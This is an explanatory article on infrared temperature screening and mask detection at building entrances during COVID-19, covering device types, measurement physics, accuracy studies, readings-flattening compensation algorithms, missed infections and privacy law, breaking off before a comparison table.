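# Automated temperature screening and mask detection at building entrances during the COVID-19 pandemic: accuracy, privacy and law

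## What the devices at the entrance did

Automated temperature screening uses infrared instruments to look for people with a fever as they arrive at an airport, shop, school, office or station. The instruments work without contact by measuring the infrared radiation that skin gives off and converting its strength into a temperature. Mask detection software finds faces in video and sorts them into masked and unmasked. Both spread quickly in 2020, when governments and businesses wanted to keep buildings open, or reopen them, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fever is a common symptom of COVID-19, so a temperature check might identify an infected visitor before that person came in. But some infected people never run a fever, and the instruments measure skin, which is cooler than the inside of the body.

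The equipment varied a good deal, but five steps describe what could happen to a person at the door:

1. Capture: a sensor takes a reading or an image.
2. Measure or classify: software turns the signal into a temperature, or into a label such as "no mask".
3. Compare: software or a guard holds the result against a rule, often a threshold of about 38 °C.
4. Act: a guard or a lock admits the person, delays them for a second check, or keeps them out.
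5. Store or delete: the operator keeps a record or lets the result go.

Most errors occur while the device is measuring, and they harm people when someone acts on them. Privacy questions arise as soon as the device captures data about a person, and any data the operator keeps adds to them.

### One visitor at each device

The simplest device is the handheld infrared thermometer. A guard asks the visitor to stand still and holds it at right angles to the visitor's forehead, at the distance the manufacturer prescribes. The display shows an estimated body temperature almost at once, and the guard compares it with the limit and decides whether to let the visitor in. *Non-contact Infrared Thermometers*, a guidance page from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lists as a drawback that the guard has to stand close enough for the two people to infect each other.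 The thermometer takes no picture, and no record ties the reading to the visitor unless somebody writes it down next to a name.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, drew a legal distinction between manual and automatic temperature checks. Manual checks were in principle outside the data protection rules if nothing was recorded, while automatic systems such as thermal cameras generally fell under them (EDPS, *Body temperature checks by EU institutions*, 2020).

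A thermal camera measures a whole face from a distance and shows it as a map of surface temperatures. Under the FDA's instructions, the visitor takes off any hat or glasses and stands alone at a fixed distance, facing the lens, with the whole face in the picture. If the operator uses a blackbody reference, an object held at a known temperature to correct the readings, it must also be in the picture. Many entrances probably did not follow these instructions, since cameras were attractive because people could keep walking, and some firms sold cameras for reading several people at once.

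Staff usually used a more accurate thermometer to recheck anyone whose camera reading was above the threshold. Under Wynn Resorts' April 2020 plan for reopening its Las Vegas hotels, security staff would watch arriving guests through thermal cameras, according to the trade magazine Security Today (2020). Anyone above 100.0 °F (37.8 °C) would go to a private area for a second reading with another kind of thermometer. Staff would turn guests away only if the second reading was also too high, and would direct them to medical care. *Thermal Imaging as Pandemic Exit Strategy*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, also describes the cameras as a way to select people for a more precise test.

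Owners set their own temperature limits. The European Parliament's automated system in Brussels refused entry above 37.7 °C, according to Petitjean's *EDPS is monitoring use of temperature checks at entrances to European institutions*. A reading of 37.9 °C would have kept a visitor out of the Parliament and sent them to the side room in Las Vegas, but it was within the 38 °C limit that Canadian airports used in 2003.

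Temperature tablets, mounted on a stand or a wall, did the work of a guard. According to the U.S. Army, employees at a headquarters building at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, leaned towards a chest-high terminal that photographed each face in a fraction of a second. A voice from the terminal told people, "Please wear your mask." *MinMoe temperature screening terminals*, a product page from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, advertises one of the most complete models, a tablet that recognises faces, checks temperatures and masks, lets people into the building and records attendance. An employee could complete these steps without meeting another person. On some models, the owner could choose whether a missing mask triggered only a spoken reminder or also kept the door shut.

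The data a tablet kept also depended largely on its settings. ID Wholesaler, an equipment dealer, told customers in its *Temperature Screening Kiosk FAQ* that the device stored a photo of each enrolled face in a database, did not save pictures of strangers by default, and logged nothing about people turned away. Other operators wanted a record of who was screened. In a trial at Shenzhen University in China, students had to have their temperature scanned three times a day for 14 days and swipe a student card each time to confirm who they were, according to Vision Systems Design, another trade magazine.

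Mask-detecting video required no new step from visitors, who might never have learned of the check. French authorities added mask-detection software to cameras in outdoor markets and on buses in Cannes, and in the Paris Metro. The software detected the faces of people passing by, labelled each as masked or unmasked, and counted the mask wearers. *France adds mask detection to CCTV capabilities*, a summary by the British campaign group Privacy International, reported that the authorities would not use the system to identify, rebuke or fine anyone.

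The devices differ most at the end of the chain:

| Device | What it captures | Who applies the rule | What happens to the visitor | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld infrared thermometer | One spot on the forehead, no image | A guard | Entry or refusal | Nothing, unless someone writes it down |
| Thermal camera | Heat image of one or more faces | Software, then a person with a thermometer | Entry, or a second check | Images, if the operator records them |
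| Temperature tablet | Skin temperature and a photo of the face | Software | The door opens or stays shut | Anything from nothing to a log with name, face and time |
| Mask-detecting video | Ordinary video | Software | Usually nothing | A count |

### Terms for errors and for data

Suppose 1,000 people enter an office and 20 of them have a fever. If a camera flags 16 of the 20, its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, is 80%. The four it misses are false negatives. If it clears 931 of the 980 people without a fever, its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, is 95%. The other 49 are false positives, sent to the side room unnecessarily, and they outnumber the 16 people correctly flagged by about three to one.

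These are the standard definitions, which *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) also uses. They mean little unless the condition being detected is specified, because a camera can be right about fever and wrong about infection. According to *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography* (Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski, 2026), heat from the surroundings can push a healthy person over the threshold, and a fever-reducing drug can bring an infected person under it.

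Which law applies to the record depends on whether it contains personal, health or biometric data. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so a lobby camera's video of a visitor's face counts even if no one has attached a name. Health data are personal data that reveal something about a person's health, such as an entry log that lists an employee with 38.4 °C and "refused". Biometric data are measurements of the body used to identify someone, such as the numerical face template that a tablet matches before it unlocks the door. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bans the processing of health data, and of biometric data used for identification, unless an exception applies.

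### From SARS to the withdrawal

Fever cameras were in use before COVID-19. During the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a related coronavirus, Singapore's Changi Airport was the first to deploy thermal scanners, which were adapted from military technology, according to *Global response to pandemic flu*. Other airports followed, and some authorities also scanned people in public places where they suspected the disease was spreading.

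Temperature screening of travellers found few cases during the 2003 SARS outbreak. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell, 2004), a World Health Organization review, reported that Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore scanned 35.7 million travellers on entry and found no cases of SARS. Some of the same places scanned a further 7.9 million on departure and also found none. Temperature checks on 13.8 million people travelling in and out of Beijing found 5,097 with a fever, 12 of whom had probable SARS. Bell did not conclude whether the scanners had deterred sick people from travelling or reassured the public, because nobody had measured either effect.

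Scanners at airports in Toronto and Vancouver screened 763,082 passengers between May and July 2003 and flagged 191 with a reading above 38 °C, according to *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005). A nurse examined those 191 and cleared every one. The Canadian government spent about Can$7.55 million on airport screening, including questionnaires, and St. John and colleagues concluded that the money would have done more good in hospitals and clinics, where sick travellers go anyway.

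Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases* that most countries stopped using thermal cameras between epidemics. But South Korea's 13 quarantine stations adopted them in 2003 and kept using them, according to *Fever Screening and Detection of Febrile Arrivals at an International Airport*. People with COVID-19 could infect others before their symptoms began, whereas Bell found no sign that SARS patients had done so. In that respect, temperature checks were less useful in 2020 than in 2003, but demand for them was far greater.

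FLIR Systems, a large American maker of thermal cameras, took $100 million of orders for screening cameras in the first quarter of 2020 and another $70 million in the second, according to *Thermal camera demand spurs FLIR sales and bookings* (2020). In April, Amazon bought 1,500 cameras from the Chinese firm Dahua for close to $10 million, Hu and Dastin (2020) reported in *Amazon turns to Chinese firm on U.S. blacklist*. The United States had blacklisted Dahua over allegations that it helped China monitor Uighurs. The cameras could run optional face recognition, which Amazon said it did not use, according to Privacy International's *Amazon buys camera systems from US government-banned Zhejiang Dahua Technology*. Smaller buyers could afford the equipment too. The technology supplier Insight offered Illinois schools a temperature tablet for about $2,500, along with software that raised an alert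 for a high temperature or a missing mask, so that no one had to watch the screen.

In April 2020 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the rules for thermal cameras to widen supply during a thermometer shortage, which made it easier for new suppliers to enter the market. Many did, and *Directory of 241 "Fever" Detector Suppliers*, from IPVM, an American publication that tests surveillance equipment, noted that most of these newcomers were relabelling other firms' products.

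*Temperature Screening Is Ineffective* (Segal and Rollet, 2020) had by August 2020 collected statements criticising the practice from health leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Ireland. In March 2021 the FDA told users, in *Improper Use of Thermal Imaging Devices* (2021), to measure one person at a time and never to rely mainly on a temperature to rule COVID-19 in or out. It said the cameras could still serve for a first assessment if used properly and alongside masks and distancing. The FDA sent warning letters to four firms for offering systems it had not cleared or authorised.

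FLIR's chief executive, Jim Cannon, told investors in August 2020 that very large organisations wanted the technology as a permanent part of their business. But third-quarter results showed the company's sales of screening cameras down by 55.5%, according to IPVM's *FLIR Overview*. At the end of 2021 an anonymous supplier told the trade press that "the market is dead", and Markus Tarin, head of the thermal imaging firm MoviTHERM, said demand had fallen by more than 80% that year. Suppliers quoted in *Not even Omicron seems likely to save the thermal EBT camera* (2021) attributed the decline to the absence of fever early in an infection, vaccination and stricter regulation. One of them, Silent Sentinel, still reported steady sales and some new interest when the Omicron variant arrived.

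Some of the consequences came after the devices had lost their appeal. Belgium's data protection authority fined two airports, and IPVM's *Belgium Fines 300,000 Euros For Privacy Violating Fever Screening* describes the fines as the first of their kind in Europe. In June 2025 the FDA exempted certain clinical thermometers, the simplest of the devices, from review before sale, but the exemption does not cover products with a thermal-imaging function.

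## How a thermal camera estimates body temperature and where the errors enter

Software in a thermal camera first converts infrared radiation into a skin temperature. In many products sold for entrances, it then uses the skin temperature to estimate oral temperature. The first step relies on well-understood physics, and a careful operator with good equipment can get it nearly right. The second depends on blood flow in the skin and on the air in the lobby, so a better sensor does little to improve it.

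### From radiation to skin temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms. A blackbody is a surface that emits as much as physics allows at its temperature. Emissivity is the ratio of what a real surface emits to that maximum, and for human skin it is about 0.98. Skin also reflects the remaining 2% or so of the infrared that falls on it from walls, lamps and heaters. The radiation leaving a face therefore has two parts:

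W = ε σ Tₛ⁴ + (1 − ε) σ Tᵣ⁴

W is the power leaving each square metre of skin, ε is the emissivity, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Tₛ is the temperature of the skin and Tᵣ that of the surroundings that the skin reflects, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Software solves the equation for Tₛ, using 0.98 for ε and the room temperature for Tᵣ. The equation ignores the air between face and lens, which has little effect over a metre or so. It also covers all wavelengths, whereas the cameras detect only a band of them, so manufacturers use a calibration curve in place of the fourth power.

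The reflected part is small, but it can matter because a fever raises skin temperature only slightly. With skin at 34 °C in a room at 22 °C, software that treated skin as a perfect blackbody would read about 0.2 °C low. If the software corrected for reflection assuming surroundings at 22 °C, but the face reflected surfaces at 50 °C, such as a large heater, the reading would be nearly 0.6 °C high.

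Sensor drift can cause larger errors. Most of these cameras use uncooled detectors, whose output shifts with room temperature even when the target's temperature stays the same. For *Statistical Study on Human Temperature Measurement by Infrared Thermography* (2022), Švantner, Lang and colleagues collected about 750 readings from healthy staff and students at a Czech university, using two cameras with a stated accuracy of ±2 °C and a cheaper one with ±5 °C. A blackbody reference held at 40 °C stayed in view throughout, and the cameras' uncorrected readings of it ranged from 38.1 to 41.7 °C. An error of that size could turn away a healthy visitor or admit one with a high fever.

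To remove this error, the software subtracts the camera's reading of the reference from its true temperature and adds the difference to every pixel. If a reference set to 35 °C reads as 34.6 °C, every pixel goes up by 0.4 °C. FDA researchers tested this correction on 596 people in *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020). It raised the correlation between facial and oral temperature by 4 to 13%, depending on the camera and the part of the face. The gain was modest, but they worked in a room with steady conditions and averaged three frames for each reading. They expected the reference to matter more at a real entrance, where the air temperature fluctuates.

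A reference cannot correct every error. A pixel that falls half on a warm spot and half on skin a degree cooler reads half a degree low, and accuracy falls with distance because each pixel covers more skin. Stray radiation inside the camera also makes warm areas read low when they are next to cool ones. Beall, Askegaard and colleagues report in *Principles and test methods of non-contact body thermometry* that a cold nose, a hat or a face mask can lower the reading at the eye by a degree or more. The camera may still pass a check against a large, evenly heated blackbody, because neighbouring pixels are then all at the same temperature.

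### From skin to body temperature

The best place to aim the camera is the inner corner of the eye, next to the tear duct. The skin there is thin and close to large vessels, and its blood comes from the internal carotid artery, which also supplies the brain. This spot is usually the warmest part of the face. The forehead has a less even blood supply, and moving air and sweat cool it more easily.

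Zhou and colleagues compared 17 ways of measuring facial temperature with oral temperatures. Forehead readings were 1.6 to 2.8 °C below the oral temperature, while the hottest point on the face was 1.2 to 1.3 °C below it. That point was at the inner corner of the eye in about 60% of images and around the mouth in about 22%. Using the hottest point anywhere on the face detected fevers as well as searching the area around the eyes, and it did not require locating the eye corners, which needed manual marking in about half the images. However, inflamed sinuses can make some other part of the face the hottest.

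Software then has to add something to the skin temperature. The simplest method is a fixed amount, but the gap between skin and core widens as the room gets colder. Beall and colleagues describe it with this relation:

T_core = T_skin + F × (T_skin − T_room)

T_core is the temperature inside the body, for which they use the oral reading, T_skin is the skin temperature at the chosen spot, and T_room is the temperature of the surroundings. F describes how well the tissue over the artery insulates it. For the inner corner of the eye, they first estimated F at 0.24, from 32 volunteers, and later at 0.16, after correcting for stray radiation. F varies with the person, the spot and probably the camera.

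If F is 0.16, a healthy person whose skin reads 35.0 °C in a room at 22 °C has a core temperature of about 37.1 °C, so a camera that always adds 2.1 °C is correct in that room. Once the same person has adjusted to a lobby at 28 °C, their skin is at about 35.8 °C and the screen shows 37.9 °C, above the limit at which the European Parliament refused entry. A visitor with a true fever of 38.0 °C in a lobby at 16 °C has skin at about 35.0 °C, so the screen shows only 37.1 °C. Beall and colleagues wrote that all but one of the several dozen systems they knew of for measuring body temperature used a fixed correction. Two of the group work for companies in the field, Thermal Diagnostics and the instrument maker Fluke, and so have a commercial interest in the argument.

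Researchers without that interest have also found that forehead temperature is a weak guide to core temperature. In *Predicting Deep Body Temperature (Tb) from Forehead Skin Temperature*, Fisher, Ciuha and colleagues (2022) housed seven young men for nine days and simulated a heatwave during the middle three. The men swallowed a radio pill that measured gut temperature and wore a sensor taped to the forehead. Because the sensor touched the skin, the experiment tested the link between skin and core temperature without any error from infrared instruments. The correlation between forehead and gut temperature was 0.59 at 22 °C and 0.41 at 25 °C, and was not statistically significant at 35 °C. The sample was small, but forehead temperature varied over almost 4 °C while gut temperature varied over less than 2 °C.

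### What the standards require

Two international documents published in 2017 set out how to keep these errors small. IEC 80601-2-59 is a standard for the equipment, and ISO/TR 13154 is a technical report that gives guidance on installing and using it. Under the IEC standard, a screening system consists of a camera and a temperature reference, and its error in the laboratory must stay within 0.5 °C for surfaces between 34 and 39 °C. The reference must be accurate to within 0.3 °C and drift by no more than 0.1 °C. The image must have at least 320 × 240 pixels over the area where the face appears, and the face should fill most of that area.

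Most entrances could not fully meet the guidance on use. It calls for a room at 20 to 24 °C and 10 to 50% relative humidity, with no draughts or lamps that cool or warm the face. Like the FDA's instructions, it calls for measuring one person at a time. The operator should take the reading at the inner corner of the eye, and visitors should have adjusted to the room and have nothing over their faces. In 2020, many of the same entrances required masks, which conflicted with this last condition.

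Švantner and colleagues concluded that following the standard, IEC 80601-2-59, produces something close to a laboratory measurement, and that mass screening could hardly meet its conditions. Beall and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can satisfy the standard without testing the camera on people, whereas the separate standard for clinical thermometers requires a trial on people for any device that adjusts its reading. They also calculate that a fixed correction can put the estimated body temperature off by 0.64 °C, even at the permitted room temperatures of 20 to 24 °C.

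### Accuracy in people

Between 2016 and 2018, FDA researchers measured students and others at a University of Maryland health centre with both handheld thermometers and thermal cameras. *Clinical evaluation of non-contact infrared thermometers* (Sullivan, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2021) covers the handheld devices. The researchers enrolled 1,113 adults and bought ten units of each of six models. After at least 20 minutes indoors, each participant held an oral thermometer under the tongue for three minutes, and an operator measured the centre of the forehead with all six models. The researchers kept each device at the manufacturer's recommended distance by fitting an adapter that held a cotton swab cut to that length, and they blotted damp foreheads dry.

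Even with that care, the results were poor. The average error ranged from about −0.9 °C to just over +0.2 °C across models, and individual errors reached −3 and +2 °C. Manufacturers claimed accuracy of ±0.2 or ±0.3 °C, but 48 to 88% of readings, depending on the model, fell outside that range. At a threshold of 38 °C, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.69 and specificity from 0.97 to 1. Four of the six models missed more than half of the people with a fever. Only two models gave consistent readings from one unit to the next.

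The model that read 0.9 °C low on average detected none of the fevers. The model with the highest sensitivity read 0.2 °C high and had the lowest specificity. A device that reads low will almost never stop a healthy visitor, so its owner gets few complaints and may well assume it is accurate. The labels also guaranteed less than they appeared to, because the ±0.3 °C in the thermometer standards applies to a laboratory test against a blackbody, and the standards set no limit on errors in people.

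Thermal cameras used largely as the standards recommend did better on the same volunteers. In *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analysed images of 1,020 people from one camera and 1,010 from another, each with a blackbody reference in view. They fitted the conversion from skin to oral temperature on 60% of the participants and tested it on the other 40%. This table compares the instruments at an oral temperature threshold of 37.5 °C, lower than the 38 °C used above. The camera rows show results for only one of the two cameras.

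| Instrument and place of measurement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Six handheld thermometers, forehead | 0.03 to 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Thermal camera, centre of forehead | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Thermal camera, around the inner corners of the eyes | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Thermal camera, hottest point of the face | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Much of the advantage came from where the camera measured. When aimed at the centre of the forehead, an expensive camera performed about as well as the best handheld thermometer. Wang and colleagues call their figures a likely best case because 95% of the participants were under 30, all of them waited at least 15 minutes before the first measurement, and the people used to test the conversion came from the same pool as those used to fit it.

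The choice of conversion formula mattered almost as much as the choice of spot. With the same camera and the hottest point of the face, sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 depending on the formula. The formula with the smallest error across all participants detected the fewest fevers. Because most participants were healthy, a formula could fit the whole group well and still be wrong about the few who were not. An ordinary straight-line fit, for example, underestimated fevers above 38.5 °C by 0.6 to 0.9 °C on average.

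Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that the right cutoff also differs between cameras. They placed two cameras side by side in the same room and measured the hottest point of each participant's face. The best skin temperature cutoff for catching all 19 participants with an oral temperature of 38 °C or more was 36.3 °C for one camera and 36.9 °C for the other. An installer who copied a threshold from another make of camera could lose most of the accuracy the researchers achieved.

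A test at a real building entrance, with systems on sale in Australia, gave weaker results. *An initial study on the agreement of body temperatures measured by infrared* (Adams, Bucknall and Kouzani, 2021) covers 107 sets of measurements taken in August 2020 from 71 staff and students arriving at Deakin University, all wearing masks. Each person stood in front of three systems twice, then used an oral thermometer. One system read the whole face, and its maker advertised that it could measure 30 people at once while recognising their faces. The other two read the inner corner of the eye, and one of those followed the ISO guidance except on masks.

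Two readings of the same person within 30 seconds differed by up to about 0.34 to 0.38 °C in 95% of cases, which is more than the ±0.3 °C that two of the makers claimed for total error. Correlation with oral temperature was highest, at 0.49, for the system that followed the guidance, compared with 0.41 for the one without a blackbody reference and 0.33 for the one that measured crowds. When the researchers pointed the system without a reference at two heated blackbodies, it was correct to within 0.1 °C, so they attributed most of its error on people to the weak relationship between skin and core temperature.

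Nobody in the Deakin study had a fever, because anyone with symptoms had to stay off the campus. Adams and colleagues therefore could not calculate sensitivity, and a weak correlation is expected when everyone's temperature is close to normal. For these reasons, the FDA's figures are the better guide to what cameras can do, while the Deakin figures show how unsteady the readings were for ordinary arrivals.

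By June 2026 the evidence was not much more settled. Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski put the reported sensitivity of thermal cameras for fever at about 60 to 90%, and found that specificity also varied widely by device, setting and threshold. They judged the cameras generally less accurate than ear or oral thermometers. They selected their literature by hand rather than through a systematic search, so the range is only a rough guide. They attribute much of the variation to a lack of shared rules for preparing people, controlling the room and calibrating the camera.

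Software may recover some of the accuracy lost in poor conditions. *Graph–Tabular Latent Fusion for Non-Contact Body Temperature Prediction from Thermal Facial Landmarks* (Ng, Belyaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on temperatures from points across the face, so that it could still work when a turned head, glasses or a mask hid some of them. The best version reduced the prediction error by about 6%. The network learned to predict the temperature at a chosen point on the face, so it does not correct for the difference between skin and core temperature.

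### Compensation algorithms

A compensation algorithm adjusts a skin reading before the device displays it as a body temperature. Some adjustment is necessary because the core is warmer than the skin, so a legitimate algorithm should display a temperature higher than the skin reading. By the relation between skin and core given above, with F at 0.16 and a constant room temperature, the displayed temperature should also rise by about 1.16 °C for every 1 °C of warming at the skin.

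IPVM checked whether products for entrances behaved that way. In *Globally deployed COVID-19 fever screening devices using infrared thermographs consistently normalize high*, Healy, Segal and colleagues (2021) tested two thermal cameras and five temperature tablets that had gone on sale in 2020 without FDA clearance. The devices displayed a temperature only when they detected a face, so the testers printed a face on paper, cut an opening in the forehead and placed a blackbody behind it. They raised the blackbody from 35 to 40 °C in steps of 0.25 °C, for 21 readings per device. At each step they took control readings with two FDA-cleared instruments, a FLIR camera and an Extech handheld thermometer.

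| Device | Lowest and highest reading (°C) | Rise in reading per 1 °C at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR camera (control) | 35.0 to 40.0 | 1.00 |
| Extech handheld, body mode (control) | 36.7 to 40.2 | 0.78 |
| Hikvision camera | 35.6 to 39.6 | 0.80 |
| Dahua camera | 35.4 to 39.4 | 0.77 |
| Meridian tablet | 36.9 to 39.8 | 0.60 |
| ZKTeco tablet | 36.3 to 39.0 | 0.58 |
| Certify tablet | 36.4 to 39.0 | 0.53 |
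| TVT tablet | 36.6 to 37.8 | 0.22 |
| Bems tablet | 36.5 to 36.8 | 0.00 |

All seven products raised low temperature readings and lowered high ones. The Bems tablet displayed a normal temperature whatever was in front of it. Bems and TVT also supplied tablets to other companies, which sold them under their own brands, so a buyer might not have known who had supplied the device.

Healy and colleagues take a skin surface of 37 °C to stand for a fever of 38 °C, and say the devices displayed it as 36.7 to 36.8 °C. Their results support that figure for the two flattest tablets. The fitted lines imply a reading of about 37.0 °C for four of the others and about 37.5 °C for the Meridian. A guard with a limit of 38 °C would have admitted the visitor in every case. For the two cameras, though, the readings depended partly on the set-up, because the testers had subtracted 1.6 °C so that a 37 °C surface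 would read 37 °C, which they say the manufacturers recommended. That adjustment does not change the flattening, which is mild in both cameras and severe only in the tablets.

IPVM also tested only one unit of each model and used no human subjects. Healy and colleagues concluded that the adjustment was intentional, but they could only infer this from the pattern of readings, and the makers' manuals, specifications and marketing did not mention it. The FDA's camera study showed that a formula fitted mostly to healthy people will pull fever readings toward normal even if nobody intends it. That could explain a small adjustment, but hardly a tablet that gives the same reading at 35 and at 40 °C.

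Other researchers have since found the same behaviour with different methods. The crowd-measuring system at Deakin displayed temperatures slightly above the oral ones, although it was reading the cooler skin of the whole face. Its readings also varied less from person to person than the oral thermometer's. Adams and colleagues suspected that a correction was moving results into an acceptable range. In the FDA's study of handheld thermometers, readings were too high at low oral temperatures and too low at high ones, and Sullivan and colleagues thought the conversion software was the likely cause.

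Beall and colleagues worked out the conversion curves of several thermometers by pointing them at a heated source. One contactless forehead model read below its own fever threshold at simulated body temperatures up to 38.8 °C, and two others did so up to 39.7 °C. One of the three was the Extech model that IPVM had used as a control, which weakens the contrast that Healy and colleagues drew between cleared and uncleared products. One of Beall's co-authors had also worked on the IPVM study, so the FDA's result is the more independent confirmation.

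Beall's group then tested four thermal cameras on people. They could not safely bring in feverish volunteers, so 28 healthy ones stood in heated tents for ten minutes, until their skin was as warm as a fever would have made it. Cameras outside the tent measured each face through an opening. Two cameras flagged 85% and 82% of the simulated fevers, and the other two flagged 5% and none. The first two also flagged 34% and 28% of the people below the threshold. The researchers expect that rate to be much lower in ordinary use, because so many of their simulated temperatures were close to the threshold.

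A flattening algorithm helps the seller because it hides a badly calibrated sensor and keeps a badly placed device from raising alarms all day. Beall and colleagues add that such a device can pass a clinical trial if the room is steady and the feverish participants are hot enough to exceed the flattened range. The device misses mild fevers, and people with mild fevers are more likely than the very sick to be trying to enter a building.

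### Sun, cold, sweat, exercise and skin colour

The accuracy studies provide the least evidence about visitors who have just walked in. Sullivan and colleagues list sun, wind and sweat among the causes of error in a forehead reading, and their protocol excluded all three. The FDA's camera researchers did much the same. Both sets of accuracy figures therefore apply to people who have sat indoors for at least 15 minutes, which few shops or stations could require.

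Skin takes minutes to adjust to a change in air temperature. After Beall and colleagues blew warm air on a face for 60 seconds, about two-thirds of the extra warmth disappeared every one to two minutes. A visitor who has been standing in the sun may therefore read high for several minutes, and one who arrives from a cold street may read low. In studies of patients under anaesthesia that the same group reviews, moving from a room at 20 °C to one at 25 °C narrowed the gap between core and forehead temperature by about 1 °C, which suggests how large the effect can be.

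Sweat cools the forehead as it evaporates. The effect of exercise is harder to predict, because exercise warms the body and changes blood flow to the skin, and sweat then cools the surface. Fisher and colleagues studied men doing seated work in a heatwave, and wrote that any method would need fresh testing on people doing physical labour. They also describe how vessels near the skin widen in a hot person to release heat but narrow in a person developing a fever to retain it. This works against screening, because skin temperature may lag behind core temperature as a fever rises, while a healthy person on a hot day looks warm.

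There is less evidence on skin colour. The IEC standard recommends an emissivity of 0.98 for all human skin, so the software makes no allowance for skin tone when it corrects for emissivity. About 14% of the participants in the FDA's studies were Black, but Sullivan and colleagues did not analyse the handheld thermometers by skin tone and asked later researchers to do so. Wang and colleagues recorded ethnicity but reported the cameras' accuracy for the group as a whole.

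Adams and colleagues report that their earlier hospital study of contactless thermometers found effects of skin tone, age and gender. At Deakin they recorded age, gender and type of mask but not skin tone. The two systems that read the eye corner underestimated women's temperatures by 0.4 to 0.5 °C more than men's, and the whole-face system had a larger error in people aged 40 or over. At a door with a single threshold, a woman screened by one of the eye-corner systems would need a higher fever than a man to be stopped.

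Hospitals also use temporal artery thermometers, which detect infrared too. A nurse slides the probe across the forehead to the temple to find the warmest point. Beall and colleagues count them as non-contact, although the probe touches the skin. Results for these thermometers, on skin colour or anything else, do not carry over to a camera a metre away or to a guard's handheld thermometer.

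## Missed infections and false alarms in temperature screening

A temperature check stops an infected visitor only if that person has a fever on arrival and the device detects it. Many people carried and spread the coronavirus without a fever, so even a perfectly accurate thermometer would have missed them.

### Fever in infected people

In April 2020 the French health ministry gave its advisory council, the Haut Conseil de la santé publique, four days to say whether shops, offices, airports and nurseries should check temperatures at the door. The council collected the early studies of COVID-19 symptoms in its *Avis relatif à un contrôle d'accès par prise de température* (2020). The share of patients with a fever ranged from nearly all to nearly none:

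| People with COVID-19 | Share with a fever |
|---|---|
| Three groups of hospital patients in China | 83%, 94% and 98% |
| Patients who saw a French family doctor or paediatrician for a respiratory infection | 78% |
| Chinese patients, including some who never went to hospital | 59% |
| French care-home residents with cognitive impairment | 55% |
| Children in hospital, several studies | 27 to 56% |
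| 80 patients, on admission | 15% |
| Elderly residents in one care-home outbreak | 4% |

The highest fever rates come from studies of people ill enough to be in hospital, and at least one of those studies counted any temperature of 37.3 °C or more under the arm as a fever. Most people arriving at an office or a shop feel well enough to go out. The device also measures them only once, so it cannot detect a fever that starts that evening. The 15% figure is probably the most relevant to entrance screening, because it describes patients at a single moment.

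People with COVID-19 are often most contagious around the start of their symptoms. One study cited by the Haut Conseil tracked virus levels in 94 patients and modelled transmission in 77 pairs of people. It estimated that 44% of those infected caught the virus before the person who infected them had symptoms, with a wide margin of error (25 to 69%). In a care home in Washington State, 48 of the 76 residents tested were infected, and 27 of them had no symptoms on the day of the test. Of these, 24 fell ill within days, and samples from 17 of those 24 contained virus that could be grown in a laboratory.

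Temperature screening can miss infected people because paracetamol lowers a temperature for a few hours, and because older people and those on long courses of corticosteroids often have only a slight fever or none. These last two groups are also among the most vulnerable to COVID-19, so a check at a care home is least reliable for the residents it is meant to protect.

### A worked example

The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how the errors combine:

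- 10,000 people visit a building, and 50 of them are infected.
- 20 of the 50 have a fever when they arrive.
- None of the 9,950 uninfected visitors has a fever.
- The guard's thermometer flags 69% of people with a fever and clears 97% of people without one. Those were the results of the model that detected the most fevers in the FDA's trial of handheld thermometers.

The thermometer flags about 14 of the 20 infected people with a fever. It also flags 3% of everyone else, which comes to about one of the 30 infected people without a fever and about 298 uninfected visitors. The guard therefore stops about 313 people, of whom about 15 are infected, a positive predictive value of about 5%. The other 35 infected people enter the building.

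The same calculation works for any inputs. Let p be the share of visitors who are infected, f the share of infected people who have a fever, s the sensitivity for fever and c the specificity. The share of infected people whom the device stops is

S = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − c)

and the positive predictive value is

PPV = p × S / (p × S + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

With the numbers above, S is 0.29 and PPV is 0.047. Only PPV depends on the prevalence, p. If only 5 of the 10,000 visitors were infected, the guard would still stop about 300 people, of whom one or two would be infected. If 500 were infected, about a third of the people stopped would be infected, but 353 infected visitors would get in. A flagged visitor is therefore more likely to be infected during a severe outbreak, but 71% of infected visitors get past the guard at any prevalence.

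A second reading with an accurate thermometer would clear nearly all the 298 uninfected people. It would not detect the 35 infected people already inside, and it would also clear the one infected person whom the first device had flagged by chance.

Lowering the threshold catches more fevers but also causes more false alarms. Hussain, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Proper use of noncontact infrared thermometry for temperature screening during COVID-19*, looked for a skin reading that would correspond to a body temperature of 37.8 °C. They pointed a general-purpose infrared thermometer at the foreheads of 51 healthy workers at a Pennsylvania hospital, from about 30 cm away. A cutoff of 35.9 °C flagged nobody, 34.4 °C flagged 6 workers, and 32.8 °C flagged 38. They had no feverish volunteers, so they estimated sensitivity by simulating readings from more than half a million recorded outpatient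 temperatures. The lowest cutoff caught 98% of the simulated fevers, and they suggested that it might suit a high-risk pandemic.

The next table compares several devices on the same 10,000 visitors. The thermal camera figures are the best from the FDA's camera study, which used a lower fever threshold of 37.5 °C, so the comparison is approximate.

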